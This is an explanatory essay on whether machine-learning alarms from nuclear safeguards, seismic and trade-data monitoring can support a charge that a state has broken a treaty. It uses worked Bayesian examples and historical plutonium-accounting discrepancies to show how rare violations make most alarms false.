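# Machine-learning findings as evidence that a state has broken a treaty

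## How does a machine's alarm become a charge against a state?

Arms control treaties restrict or ban weapons, and most of the important ones include some way to check that the parties comply, called verification. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate in Vienna, check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. Other treaties ban nuclear test explosions, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and their verification ranges from a worldwide network of sensors to almost nothing.

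Verification produces more data than people can easily review. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectorates and governments have started to sort this material with machine learning, software that learns patterns from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A machine-learning finding is any output of such a system, whether a score, a label or a written assessment, that somebody offers as a sign of a violation.

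A public charge is an open accusation by a government or treaty body that a named state has cheated. Normally, after the software raises an alarm, an analyst reviews it, officials ask the state for clarification, and inspectors visit. If doubts remain, a treaty body or government may make a noncompliance finding, which is a formal decision that the state has broken its obligations. The public charge comes with that decision or after it. A government acting alone can skip most of these steps.

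### What an alarm is

Some systems produce an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an observation is compared with past data but does not show why it is unusual. Other systems are classifiers, which assign an observation to a category, such as explosion or earthquake, usually with a number for how well it fits. With either kind, somebody has to choose a threshold. An output above the threshold is an alarm, and the case goes to a human.

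Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,100 old cases, of which 100 are known violations and 1,000 are known to be innocent activities. The system gives each case a score from 0 to 10. The table shows the results at two thresholds, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | 100 real violations | 1,000 innocent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5: alarm | 95 caught | 100 false alarms |
| Threshold at 5: no alarm | 5 missed | 900 correctly ignored |
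| Threshold at 8: alarm | 70 caught | 10 false alarms |
| Threshold at 8: no alarm | 30 missed | 990 correctly ignored |

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that raise an alarm, which is 95 percent at the lower threshold and 70 percent at the higher one. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, and it drops from 10 percent at the lower threshold to 1 percent at the higher one. The software and the scores are the same in both halves of the table. Raising the threshold removed 90 false alarms but added 25 missed violations. A better system can improve both rates, but with any given system the developer has to worsen one to improve the other.

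Where to put the threshold depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm, and engineers can't settle that by themselves. Presentation notes from an IAEA technical meeting on artificial intelligence call for surveillance software that penalises misses. This makes sense for a camera in a reactor hall, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an inspector's time. It is less obviously right for an alarm that a foreign minister might cite in a speech. Inspectorates set detection targets long before they had trained models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA measures enough randomly chosen items at declared sites to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material. That figure comes from sampling statistics, not machine learning.

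A treaty prohibits particular acts, such as diverting plutonium from a declared store, whereas an anomaly score measures distance from past data. A plant that replaces its crane will look unusual, and so will a company that starts importing a new product, even if neither has done anything prohibited. A violation that has gone on quietly for years may look ordinary because it is part of the past data. Classifiers get somewhat closer to the treaty's terms, because a developer can choose categories that resemble them. But quarries set off explosions too, so even a correct label of "explosion" doesn't establish that anyone tested a nuclear weapon. Many obligations also depend on facts that no sensor records, such as what a machine tool is for or whether the state declared a building.

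### Where such tools are in use

Computers at the nuclear test ban treaty organisation (CTBTO) compile lists of seismic events, which analysts then revise. The computers use signals from a network of 300 stations, according to Baker.

Video review is probably the clearest case of machine learning at work in an inspectorate. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, built a tool for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and describes it in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Inspectors trained the tool to pick out footage in which something relevant may have happened. In the Centre's example, the events that need close manual review fall from 700 in six months to 11. This 98 percent drop measures saved labour and is little evidence of accuracy. The Centre also states that the tool still catches everything that matters, citing a lengthy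 period of testing with inspectors, but it gives no miss rate.

The IAEA has the same problem on a larger scale. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, a paper on image review from a US national laboratory, expect the growing volume of surveillance data to keep straining the agency's resources. The agency already uses AI to review footage and rank open-source information, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its summary of a workshop it held in January 2025. The summary also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors, "nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

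Trade records are the third big source. An article in WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, proposes searching for illicit transfers of strategic goods by outlier detection, which means finding the few records that don't resemble the rest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), two US nonprofits, tried a similar approach over two years. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes the work in enough detail to show what such a system produces.

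C4ADS tested whether analysts could find unknown front companies, firms that buy on behalf of a hidden customer, using only public trade data. The data came from bills of lading, shipping documents that name the sender and receiver of each consignment. In the first attempt, which used little automation, analysts took companies that the US and Japanese governments had already listed as buyers for Pakistan's nuclear programme, traced their overseas suppliers, and looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from the same suppliers. Starting from 55 known entities and about 36,000 shipments, they identified 3,080 new "entities of concern". During the research, the US Department of Commerce added at least six of the companies C4ADS had rated particularly high risk to its Entity List, a register of foreign firms subject to special export restrictions. Sharing a supplier with a listed buyer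 is a reason to look at a company, but most of the 3,080 may have done nothing wrong.

The project then tried two kinds of model. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was meant to recognise shipments by companies already on the lists, even when a clerk had misspelled the name. In one weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46. Analysts reviewed these in about an hour and judged two to be false positives. A correct flag meant only that the shipment involved a listed company, and nobody tested whether the cargo was illegal. Reviewing the 46 flagged shipments also doesn't show how many the model missed among the other 6,133.

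The second model went after companies that nobody had listed. This was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a record and then rebuild it from the compressed version. The engineers trained it on all shipments except those by companies with reported ties to the country's weapons programmes. After training, it could rebuild ordinary shipments with little error and did worse on shipments unlike those it had trained on. The size of the error served as the anomaly score. Analysts then looked at unknown shipments whose errors resembled those of known high-risk ones. (Any secret procurement that was already hiding in the "normal" training data would have taught the model to treat such shipments as normal, which is the weak point of the method.)

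The autoencoder produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million rows of trade data, roughly one for every 86,000 records. While the project was running, the Department of Commerce added to the Entity List at least four companies that the model had flagged. These listings don't establish a hit rate of 8 percent, because the department may not list every guilty company, and a listing isn't independent proof of guilt.

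One of the leads was a company the model picked out about 30 minutes from a research laboratory and enrichment facility with known links to a nuclear weapons programme. Analysts found no trace of its business online or in corporate registries. It had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and spectrophotometers, and the department took action against two of its foreign suppliers for proliferation activities. This is a very good lead, but only some lathes and valves fall under export controls, and the descriptions in the trade records were too thin to tell whether these did. Arterburn and colleagues say that experts have to review the model's output and draw the conclusions.

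A company's breach of export law does not by itself show that a state has broken a treaty. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so a Pakistani firm that buys controlled equipment for the country's nuclear programme may break the supplier country's export law without Pakistan breaking the treaty. Even where the state is a party, an accuser has to show that the purchase served something the treaty forbids and that the state was responsible for it. The trade study made no such claims about any state.

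### From the alarm to a finding

The nuclear safeguards system has the most developed procedure for handling an alarm, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. A camera is mounted over the pond where a power reactor keeps its spent fuel. One night the software flags a large object moving across the hall, but the operator has declared no fuel transfer for that date.

An inspector compares the footage with the operator's declarations, the other cameras and the seals on the equipment. If a crew moving scaffolding set off the alarm, the inquiry ends. This step depends on the inspector being willing to overrule the software and noticing things it did not flag.

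If the footage remains puzzling, the IAEA asks the state about it, which Baker describes as the agency's default response to a significant inconsistency. The agency may request more information or repeat its measurements, sometimes with a process line shut down while staff recount the inventory. It can also ask for a special inspection, with access beyond the usual. In the spent-fuel example, a recount would probably settle the matter by showing whether all the assemblies are in the pond.

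An alarm is harder to investigate when it concerns a place the state never declared, such as a building in a satellite image, and what the IAEA can do then depends partly on what the state has signed. A standard safeguards agreement gives the agency very limited means of investigating such a place. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA developed after Iraq came close to a bomb through secret facilities in the early 1990s. It gives inspectors access to a much wider range of locations, with some exceptions.

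Baker explains this order of steps. Some methods are cheap to use on a large scale but have high false-positive rates, while others are reliable but expensive. An efficient inspectorate uses the cheap ones to find suspect locations and the expensive ones to find out what is there. For the cheap methods, Baker has in mind sources such as tips from national intelligence agencies, which supply most of the IAEA's leads on undeclared sites, and adds that an accusation resting entirely on such tips would not be credible. Baker doesn't discuss trained models there, but an anomaly score, like a tip, seems to be a reason to send inspectors.

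Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the last, formal step. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred" and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can make this finding by a simple majority of those present and voting.

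*IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) shows that this is much less automatic in practice. Member states have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. The Director General may try to resolve the problem with the state before the Board hears of it. The Board tends to ask for more verification, and safeguards agreements oblige it to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The choice of term is also negotiable. In 2003 the United States wanted the agency to use the term "non-compliance" about Iran because that would help send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were trying to negotiate and preferred to wait. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei took legal advice and wrote of "breaches" instead.

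Few cases get this far. Findlay counts eight from 1991 to 2016, and VCDNP (2022), a Vienna centre for disarmament studies, counts six. VCDNP probably leaves out South Korea and Egypt, where a single report resolved matters to the Board's satisfaction.

A state can also be found in noncompliance without proof that it diverted material. According to Baker, the IAEA can report a state because it is unable to verify compliance, though it seems to reserve this for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations. If the operator of the spent-fuel pond refuses the recount, the refusal may become the breach, even if the original alarm was false. A weak machine-learning alarm can therefore be useful by prompting a fair question, since the answer becomes the evidence. But a system that produces many false alarms also prompts many questions, and each one gives a state with other secrets another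 chance to refuse.

The recent Iran case followed roughly this path, though it began with uranium traces rather than a machine's alarm. The agency had spent years investigating the traces, which were found at undeclared sites, and Iran had failed to explain them (Al-Monitor, 2026). In June 2025 the Board considered a resolution whose draft, quoted by PBS, cited Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board found Iran non-compliant that month but reported the case to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* stresses that such a finding does not confirm a secret weapons programme. The distinction mattered in practice,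 since Israel attacked Iran one day after the June resolution.

### Who has the last word

For nuclear safeguards the decision lies with the Board, whose members represent governments. The agency's technical staff supply the evidence.

The CTBTO sends states data and analysis, but under the test ban treaty each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but it has not entered into force, so no state can demand one yet. For now, a government that suspects a test has to make its case from sensor data and any intelligence of its own.

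For chemical weapons, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigate, and its member states decide how to respond through an Executive Council and a conference of all parties. The member states can take grave cases to the United Nations. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

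Individual governments also make charges on their own authority. The US State Department sends Congress an annual report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. The accused state has no vote on the report and no right to a hearing. A machine-learning finding would need the fewest steps to become a public charge this way, because no international inspector or board has to agree first. Any checking happens inside the accusing government, under its own rules about how sure it needs to be.

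### Has a charge ever rested on a machine's output alone?

No documented public charge against a state appears to have been based solely on a machine-learning finding. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because governments seldom disclose which software sorted their intelligence and could rely heavily on a classifier without mentioning it.

*The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*, a commentary from Transcend Media Service, attributes the June 2025 finding on Iran to data-analysis software from the US company Palantir. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, rejected this idea in October 2025, saying that AI helps to filter and order information while inspectors draw the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written meeting summary. The grounds in the resolution favour Grossi's account, since unexplained uranium and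 years of poor cooperation don't depend on an anomaly score. But they don't show how far software influenced which sites and documents the agency looked at.

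## How often is an alarm false when cheating is rare?

In the developer's invented test, a threshold of 8 produced 80 alarms, and 70 of them were real. The test included 100 violations among 1,100 cases, but hardly anyone believes that one monitored site in eleven is breaking a treaty. If violations are rarer in the field, a larger share of the alarms there will be false, even though the software's error rates stay the same.

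### What one alarm is worth

Suppose an inspectorate monitors 2,000 sites for five years, which makes 10,000 site-years, and its software gives one verdict per site per year. The base rate is 1 in 1,000, the sensitivity is 95 percent and the false-positive rate is 1 percent. (These numbers are invented too.)

Ten of the site-years involve a violation, and on average 9.5 of those raise an alarm. One percent of the other 9,990, about 100, also raise an alarm. The inspectorate therefore gets about 109 alarms, of which 9.5 are real. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real violations, is about 9 percent.

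A 1 percent false-positive rate means that an innocent site has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm. It does not mean that a site with an alarm has only a 1 percent chance of being innocent. Pollanen (2025) calls confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a mathematical study of mass screening.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It follows from the fact that there are two ways to work out how often a violation and an alarm occur together. Reading the vertical bar as "given", they are the two sides of this equation:

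P(alarm) × P(violation | alarm) = P(violation) × P(alarm | violation)

The same holds for innocent sites:

P(alarm) × P(innocent | alarm) = P(innocent) × P(alarm | innocent)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one cancels P(alarm) and leaves the rule in odds form:

odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(alarm | violation) divided by P(alarm | innocent), or sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a medical example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a positive test is three times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. The odds that a patient who tests positive is sick are then 3 to 4, or a 43 percent probability.

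In the treaty example, the odds of a violation before the alarm are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The odds after the alarm are therefore 95 to 999, a probability of 8.7 percent. This is almost 90 times the probability before the alarm and an excellent reason to send an inspector, but compliance is still about ten times as likely as a violation.

To be 95 percent certain, an accuser needs odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 19 × 999, or about 19,000. The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate when sensitivity stays at 95 percent.

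| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | False alarms in 10,000 site-years | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 10 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.005% | 19,000 | 0.5 | 95% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help. A system that caught every violation but kept the 1 percent false-positive rate would raise the probability from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. Nearly everything depends on a very low false-positive rate, and it is far from obvious that anyone could measure a rate of 1 in 20,000 for a real country. (The 95 percent is only an illustration, since governments don't agree on how sure an accuser has to be.)

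### Looking again and looking everywhere

Software that analyzes satellite images or trade records usually produces a result more than once a year. If it checks each site every week, and each check has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an innocent site has a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99^52). In the example, that makes roughly 4,000 innocent site-years with a false alarm, against 10 real violations, so an accuser who treated every site with an alarm as a violator would be right about once in 400 times.

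The inspectorate could raise the threshold until the weekly false-positive rate was about 0.02 percent, which would bring the yearly rate back to 1 percent, but it would then miss more violations. It could also count each site's alarms over the year. An innocent site has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of raising five or more in a year, so a secret building that triggered the software in 40 weeks out of 52 would stand out clearly.

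That remedy works only if the weekly errors are independent, and often they won't be. A new crane that causes a classifier to raise a false alarm in March will probably do the same in April, and then an innocent site also produces 40 alarms. By Pollanen's rough approximation, if chance conditions tend to last for a month, a year of daily observations is equivalent to only about six independent ones.

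A related mistake is to search many places and dates and report the most suspicious result. Suppose an analyst has a year of weekly scores for 10,000 sites, 520,000 scores in all, and publishes the highest. If an innocent site reaches such a score in only one week out of 100,000, the search would still turn up about five such scores even if nobody were cheating. The same score would be far stronger evidence if the analyst had chosen the site and week beforehand, for some other reason. An accuser who quotes a small probability should therefore also disclose how many sites and dates the software searched.

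Pollanen gives an example about screening people rather than states. A system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, and an innocent person matches each attribute with probability 0.5 percent. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes is about 3 in 10^35. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, and the chance of that is about 0.02 percent. In a city of a million innocent people, it flags about 226. This false-alarm rate is very low, much lower than in the treaty example, but a prosecutor who looks at the 15 matches afterwards may wrongly quote the probability for those particular 15.

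Forensic statisticians have long disputed whether a search weakens the evidence it finds. As Pollanen recounts it, Stockmarr argued that searching a large DNA database makes a coincidental match more likely, while Balding argued that a match has the same likelihood ratio however the police found it. Pollanen thinks each is right in different cases. A DNA profile matches a stranger with a probability of about one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles will almost never produce a false match, whereas screening on many weak attributes produces hundreds of false matches. Treaty monitoring with a 1 percent false-positive rate is like the screening case, since it yields about 100 false alarms and 9.5 true ones.

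The likelihood ratio stays at 95 when the inspectorate searches more sites. But if only the search drew attention to a site, there is no other evidence against it, so its prior odds come from the base rate alone.

### Which base rate?

The figure of 1 in 1,000 was an assumption. Estimating the real figure requires choosing a comparison class, the set of cases in which to count violations. Findlay's eight IAEA noncompliance cases between 1991 and 2016 are a possible starting point. For most of that time the NPT bound around 180 states without nuclear weapons, which gives about 4,500 state-years. The table shows results for the example's detector, which has a likelihood ratio of 95, under three ways of counting the same eight cases.

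| Way of counting | Base rate | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per state per year | 1 in 560 | 14% |
| Years in violation, if each case lasted ten years | 1 in 56 | 63% |
| New cases per site per year, if each state has ten sites and each case involved one | 1 in 5,600 | 2% |

None of these is simply the correct one. If the software classifies each site, the base rate has to be per site, and a violation lasting ten years should count in all ten. The ten years and the ten sites are invented, but an inspectorate would have to make similar assumptions, and the answer would depend heavily on them.

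The record also leaves out violations that nobody discovered. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, in a period with at most a few known attempts at serious violations. The older safeguards system repeatedly missed secret facilities, as in Iraq. If the eight cases are only half the true number, the probability in the top row rises from 14 to 25 percent. However, some of the eight were failures to report material or experiments. A government alleging a weapons programme needs the base rate for weapons programmes alone, which is smaller.

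Monitoring can change the base rate of cheating. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a government that doesn't know whether its treaty partner will comply anyway, cheat anyway, or comply only for fear of detection. Good monitoring deters the third kind of partner from cheating, so violations become rarer and a larger share of alarms is false. A low positive predictive value can therefore result from successful deterrence. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, similarly uses a simple model to argue that one verification scheme can produce more ambiguous evidence than another and still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

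Governments can reasonably object that they don't pick their suspects at random. Suppose earlier evidence, such as uranium traces that a state can't explain, has already put the probability of a violation at a site at 10 percent. The prior odds are then 1 to 9, and a single alarm from the same detector raises the probability to 91 percent. The 9 percent figure therefore applies only to alarms from a general search.

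But the higher prior has to come from separate evidence. If an analyst put the site on the watch list because of a satellite image, and the classifier then raises an alarm over the same image, the government has counted one piece of evidence twice. Suspect sites also tend to get more attention, which brings more false alarms. Pollanen compares two invented neighbourhoods with 100,000 innocent residents each. The authorities watch one more closely, so its residents are four times as likely to match any given attribute, and it produces 23 times as many false alerts. A closely watched state could build up a long list of alarms in the same way without having done anything wrong.

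Other governments may also reject the prior. Reasoning correctly from the same alarm, an ally that first put the chance of cheating at 10 percent would raise it to 91 percent, while a neutral state that first put it at 1 in 1,000 would raise it only to 9 percent.

### When a second piece of evidence helps

When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If a second detector has the same error rates but uses different data and makes unrelated errors, the combined likelihood ratio is 95 × 95, or 9,025. About nine of the ten real violations trigger both detectors, as does only about one of the 9,990 innocent site-years. When both detectors raise an alarm, there is therefore a 90 percent chance that the violation is real.

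Most of this gain disappears if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In the table, the second detector catches 95 percent of the violations the first one caught, but the share of the first one's false alarms that it repeats varies.

| Share of false alarms that the second detector repeats | Innocent cases with both alarms | Real violations with both alarms | Probability that a double alarm is real |
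|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 9 | 15% |

Separate pieces of evidence can easily share an error. Two companies may train their classifiers on the same archive of images, or two intelligence agencies may rely on the same defector without knowing it. An innocent new boiler house could set off both a heat sensor and a camera. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst has to estimate how likely it would be if the site were innocent and had already set off the earlier alarm.

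A Bayesian network can keep track of such dependence. It is a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability attached to each link. *An in-depth case study*, by Beaumont, Day and colleagues, presents one for a nuclear arms control inspection that uses an information barrier, a device that lets inspectors learn a limited result without seeing secret details. A Bayesian network makes the assumptions visible, but people still have to supply the probabilities.

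Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, plans for a second test from the start. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit. To detect them, an inspection satellite would fire a beam of high-energy photons at another satellite and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off in response. This method relies on nuclear physics, not machine learning. Huber's calculations cover 7,852 Starlink satellites, with a 90 percent chance of detecting a warhead and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which implies about eight false alarms. If one of the satellites carried a warhead, any given alarm would have only about a 10 percent chance of being correct.

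Huber follows every positive result with a second inspection at closer range that measures gamma rays. In the simulations, a warhead keeps emitting them for about a thousandth of a second because each fission sets off others, while a lump of depleted uranium practically stops after a hundredth of that time. A burst of background neutrons that caused a false positive in the first test shouldn't produce these lingering gamma rays, so the two tests' errors are plausibly independent. Huber assumes for simplicity that the second test eliminates all false positives, and nobody has flown either instrument.

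### How nuclear accounting lives with statistical alarms

Inspectors have dealt with statistical alarms in nuclear material accounting for decades. These alarms come from measurements and conventional statistics rather than trained models, but the problem of false alarms is the same.

At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium in bulk, as powder or liquid, the operator periodically compares what the books say with what is there. The gap is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

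MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

At a store of sealed, countable items, MUF should be zero. At a bulk plant, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to equipment. The agency's benchmark for the uncertainty of the balance is 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant and 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Inspectors check whether the MUF is too large for measurement error to explain, and typically set the limit at two or three standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. At a plant where nothing has been diverted, chance alone would put the MUF outside a two-standard-deviation limit about 4.6 percent of the time, and outside a three-standard-deviation limit about 0.3 percent of the time.

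The agency chooses what false-alarm probability to accept before running the test, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors must investigate, and gives 1 percent as a typical value. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reports that an advisory group's guidelines from the 1970s allowed 5 percent, with a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the group offered these figures as provisional planning aids, not requirements. Engineers still use similar figures as design targets. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) aims for 5 percent false alarms and 10 percent missed diversions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18, and warns against using the signal as the sole indicator of diversion.

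At a large plant, the test is also weak because measurement error can hide the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With a 1 percent measurement uncertainty and one inventory a year, the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Miller's figure comes from the formula 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput, where 3.29 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 95 percent chance of detection. The standard deviation is therefore about 75 kilograms. Stealing 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to only about 6 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so for a theft of that size an alarm is almost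 worthless as evidence of guilt, and the absence of one is almost worthless as evidence of innocence.

Lyman says 246 kilograms would have to be diverted before anyone could conclude "with 95% certainty" that a diversion had occurred. The formula shows only that a loss of that size would set off the alarm 95 percent of the time. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of 19, the probability of such a diversion after an alarm would be about 2 percent.

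Two plants at Tokai in Japan show how long it can take to confirm an innocent explanation. At the plutonium fuel plant, which started up in 1988, MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. According to the campaign newsletter WISE (1994), Japanese officials said the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. The operator could measure this residue in place, but only to within about 15 percent, or around 10 kilograms on a total of 69. Even if nearly all of the plutonium was dust, the IAEA could not rule out the theft of a bomb's worth by measurement alone. The operator resisted cutting the boxes open until a US campaign group made the discrepancy public. By November 1996, the operator had spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment and had reduced MUF to less than 10 kilograms, according to Lyman.

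The discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant was larger. It was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between the plutonium that reactor operators calculated they had sent and the amount the plant measured on arrival. Between the plant's opening in 1977 and September 2002, this difference grew to 206 kilograms. Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, and the IAEA warns that repeating a measurement cannot reduce it. Over 25 years, such errors can add up to a large amount.

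In *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2003), accounted for 147 of the 206 kilograms. It found that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste without passing through the measuring tank, 29 had decayed radioactively, and 12 had stayed on the discarded metal tubes that had held the fuel. The remaining 59 kilograms were about 0.9 percent of all the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the measurement and calculation errors. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) puts the total extracted at 6.9 tons, which is consistent with that percentage.

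The IAEA endorsed the revised figures and said it was confident that nobody had diverted any material. It based this conclusion on cameras, seals and inspections at the plant as well as on the accounts. Lyman doubts that the ministry could know the three components so precisely, because plutonium in waste and on fuel tubes is hard to measure. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency and Japan agreed on sampling the waste in 1996 and that Japan received the results in 1998. The final correction took until 2003. The remaining 59 kilograms is within the expected error but is still enough for about seven bombs. The finding of no diversion is probably right, but it is a judgement from all the evidence, and the balance alone could not prove it.

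In February 2005 Britain published accounts showing 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield, its main reprocessing site. The trade department called this an auditing issue that involved no actual material (The Irish Times, *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*). The trade outlet edie put the gap at around 0.5 percent of throughput, where an uncertainty of up to 1 percent is accepted, and Ball (2005), in *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant*, found no evidence of a loss. Britain already had nuclear weapons and little reason to steal from its own civil plant, so diversion was very unlikely to begin with. Other governments might have interpreted the same gap differently in a country they already suspected.

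A few months later a different discrepancy at Sellafield turned out to be real. In March 2005 safeguards staff at the site's Thorp plant noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference, about eight months after a feed pipe had begun to leak. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that a camera inspection on April 20 found 83,000 litres of highly radioactive solution in the cell below. According to Lyman, it held an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. The alarm had correctly detected a loss, but the plutonium was still inside the building and nobody had diverted it.

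## Can a system's error rate be known for a country where it was never tested?

In the worked example, an accuser who wanted to be 95 percent certain from one alarm needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000. To show that a system meets that rate, a developer has to run it on innocent cases and count the false alarms. If the test includes too few cases, a system with a higher rate could still produce no false alarms by luck.

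Suppose a system's true false-positive rate is p and the developer tests it on n independent innocent cases. The chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than about 3/n, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n innocent cases produce no false alarms, the false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

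The last column of the table assumes 2,000 monitored sites with one verdict per site per year, as in the earlier example.

| Target rate | Cases needed if none raises a false alarm | Cases needed if one does | Years of testing if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 15 |
| 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 60,000 | 95,000 | 30 |

Thirty years is optimistic, because the same site in two successive years is hardly two independent cases.

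Published tests are much smaller than this. Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026), in *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, trained a neural network to tell earthquakes, quarry blasts and background noise apart in recordings from the US Pacific Northwest. It correctly classified 97.56 percent of 900 test recordings, including all 300 recordings of noise. By the rule of three, it could still mistake up to 1 percent of noise for an event. Each recording lasts 90 seconds, and a day contains 960 such stretches, so a 1 percent error rate would mean nearly ten false events a day from one station. For a test ban, mistaking an earthquake for a blast is worse. The published precision and recall figures imply that the network did this with 8 of 300 earthquakes, or 2.7 percent.

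There are far fewer known violations than innocent cases, so sensitivity is even harder to measure than the false-positive rate. A system that catches all ten of ten known violations could still have a sensitivity as low as 74 percent. This uncertainty weakens the accuser's case less, however, because a drop in sensitivity from 100 to 74 percent reduces the likelihood ratio by only about a quarter.

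### Which innocent cases count

The rule of three applies only if the test cases resemble a random draw from the cases the system will be used on. A test on sixty thousand innocent warehouses in Belgium can therefore put an upper limit on the false-positive rate for Belgian warehouses. To set a limit for another country, testers would need cases from that country, recorded by the sensors that will be used there. The cases would have to include innocent sites that could be mistaken for violations, such as a quarry that blasts at night or a factory that moves its own cranes around. Testers would also need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge that each case was innocent.

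An inspectorate can estimate an upper limit on the false-positive rate without ground truth. If it runs the system on 10,000 cases in the suspect country and gets five alarms, at most five are false, so the false-positive rate there is probably not much above 1 in 2,000. But the inspectorate can't infer the system's sensitivity from this count, because a system that can't recognise this country's violations would also raise few alarms. The false-positive rate may also be much higher for the kind of site in dispute than for the country as a whole. If only three of the 10,000 cases are plants that work with uranium, the results from the other 9,997 are weak evidence of the rate at those plants.

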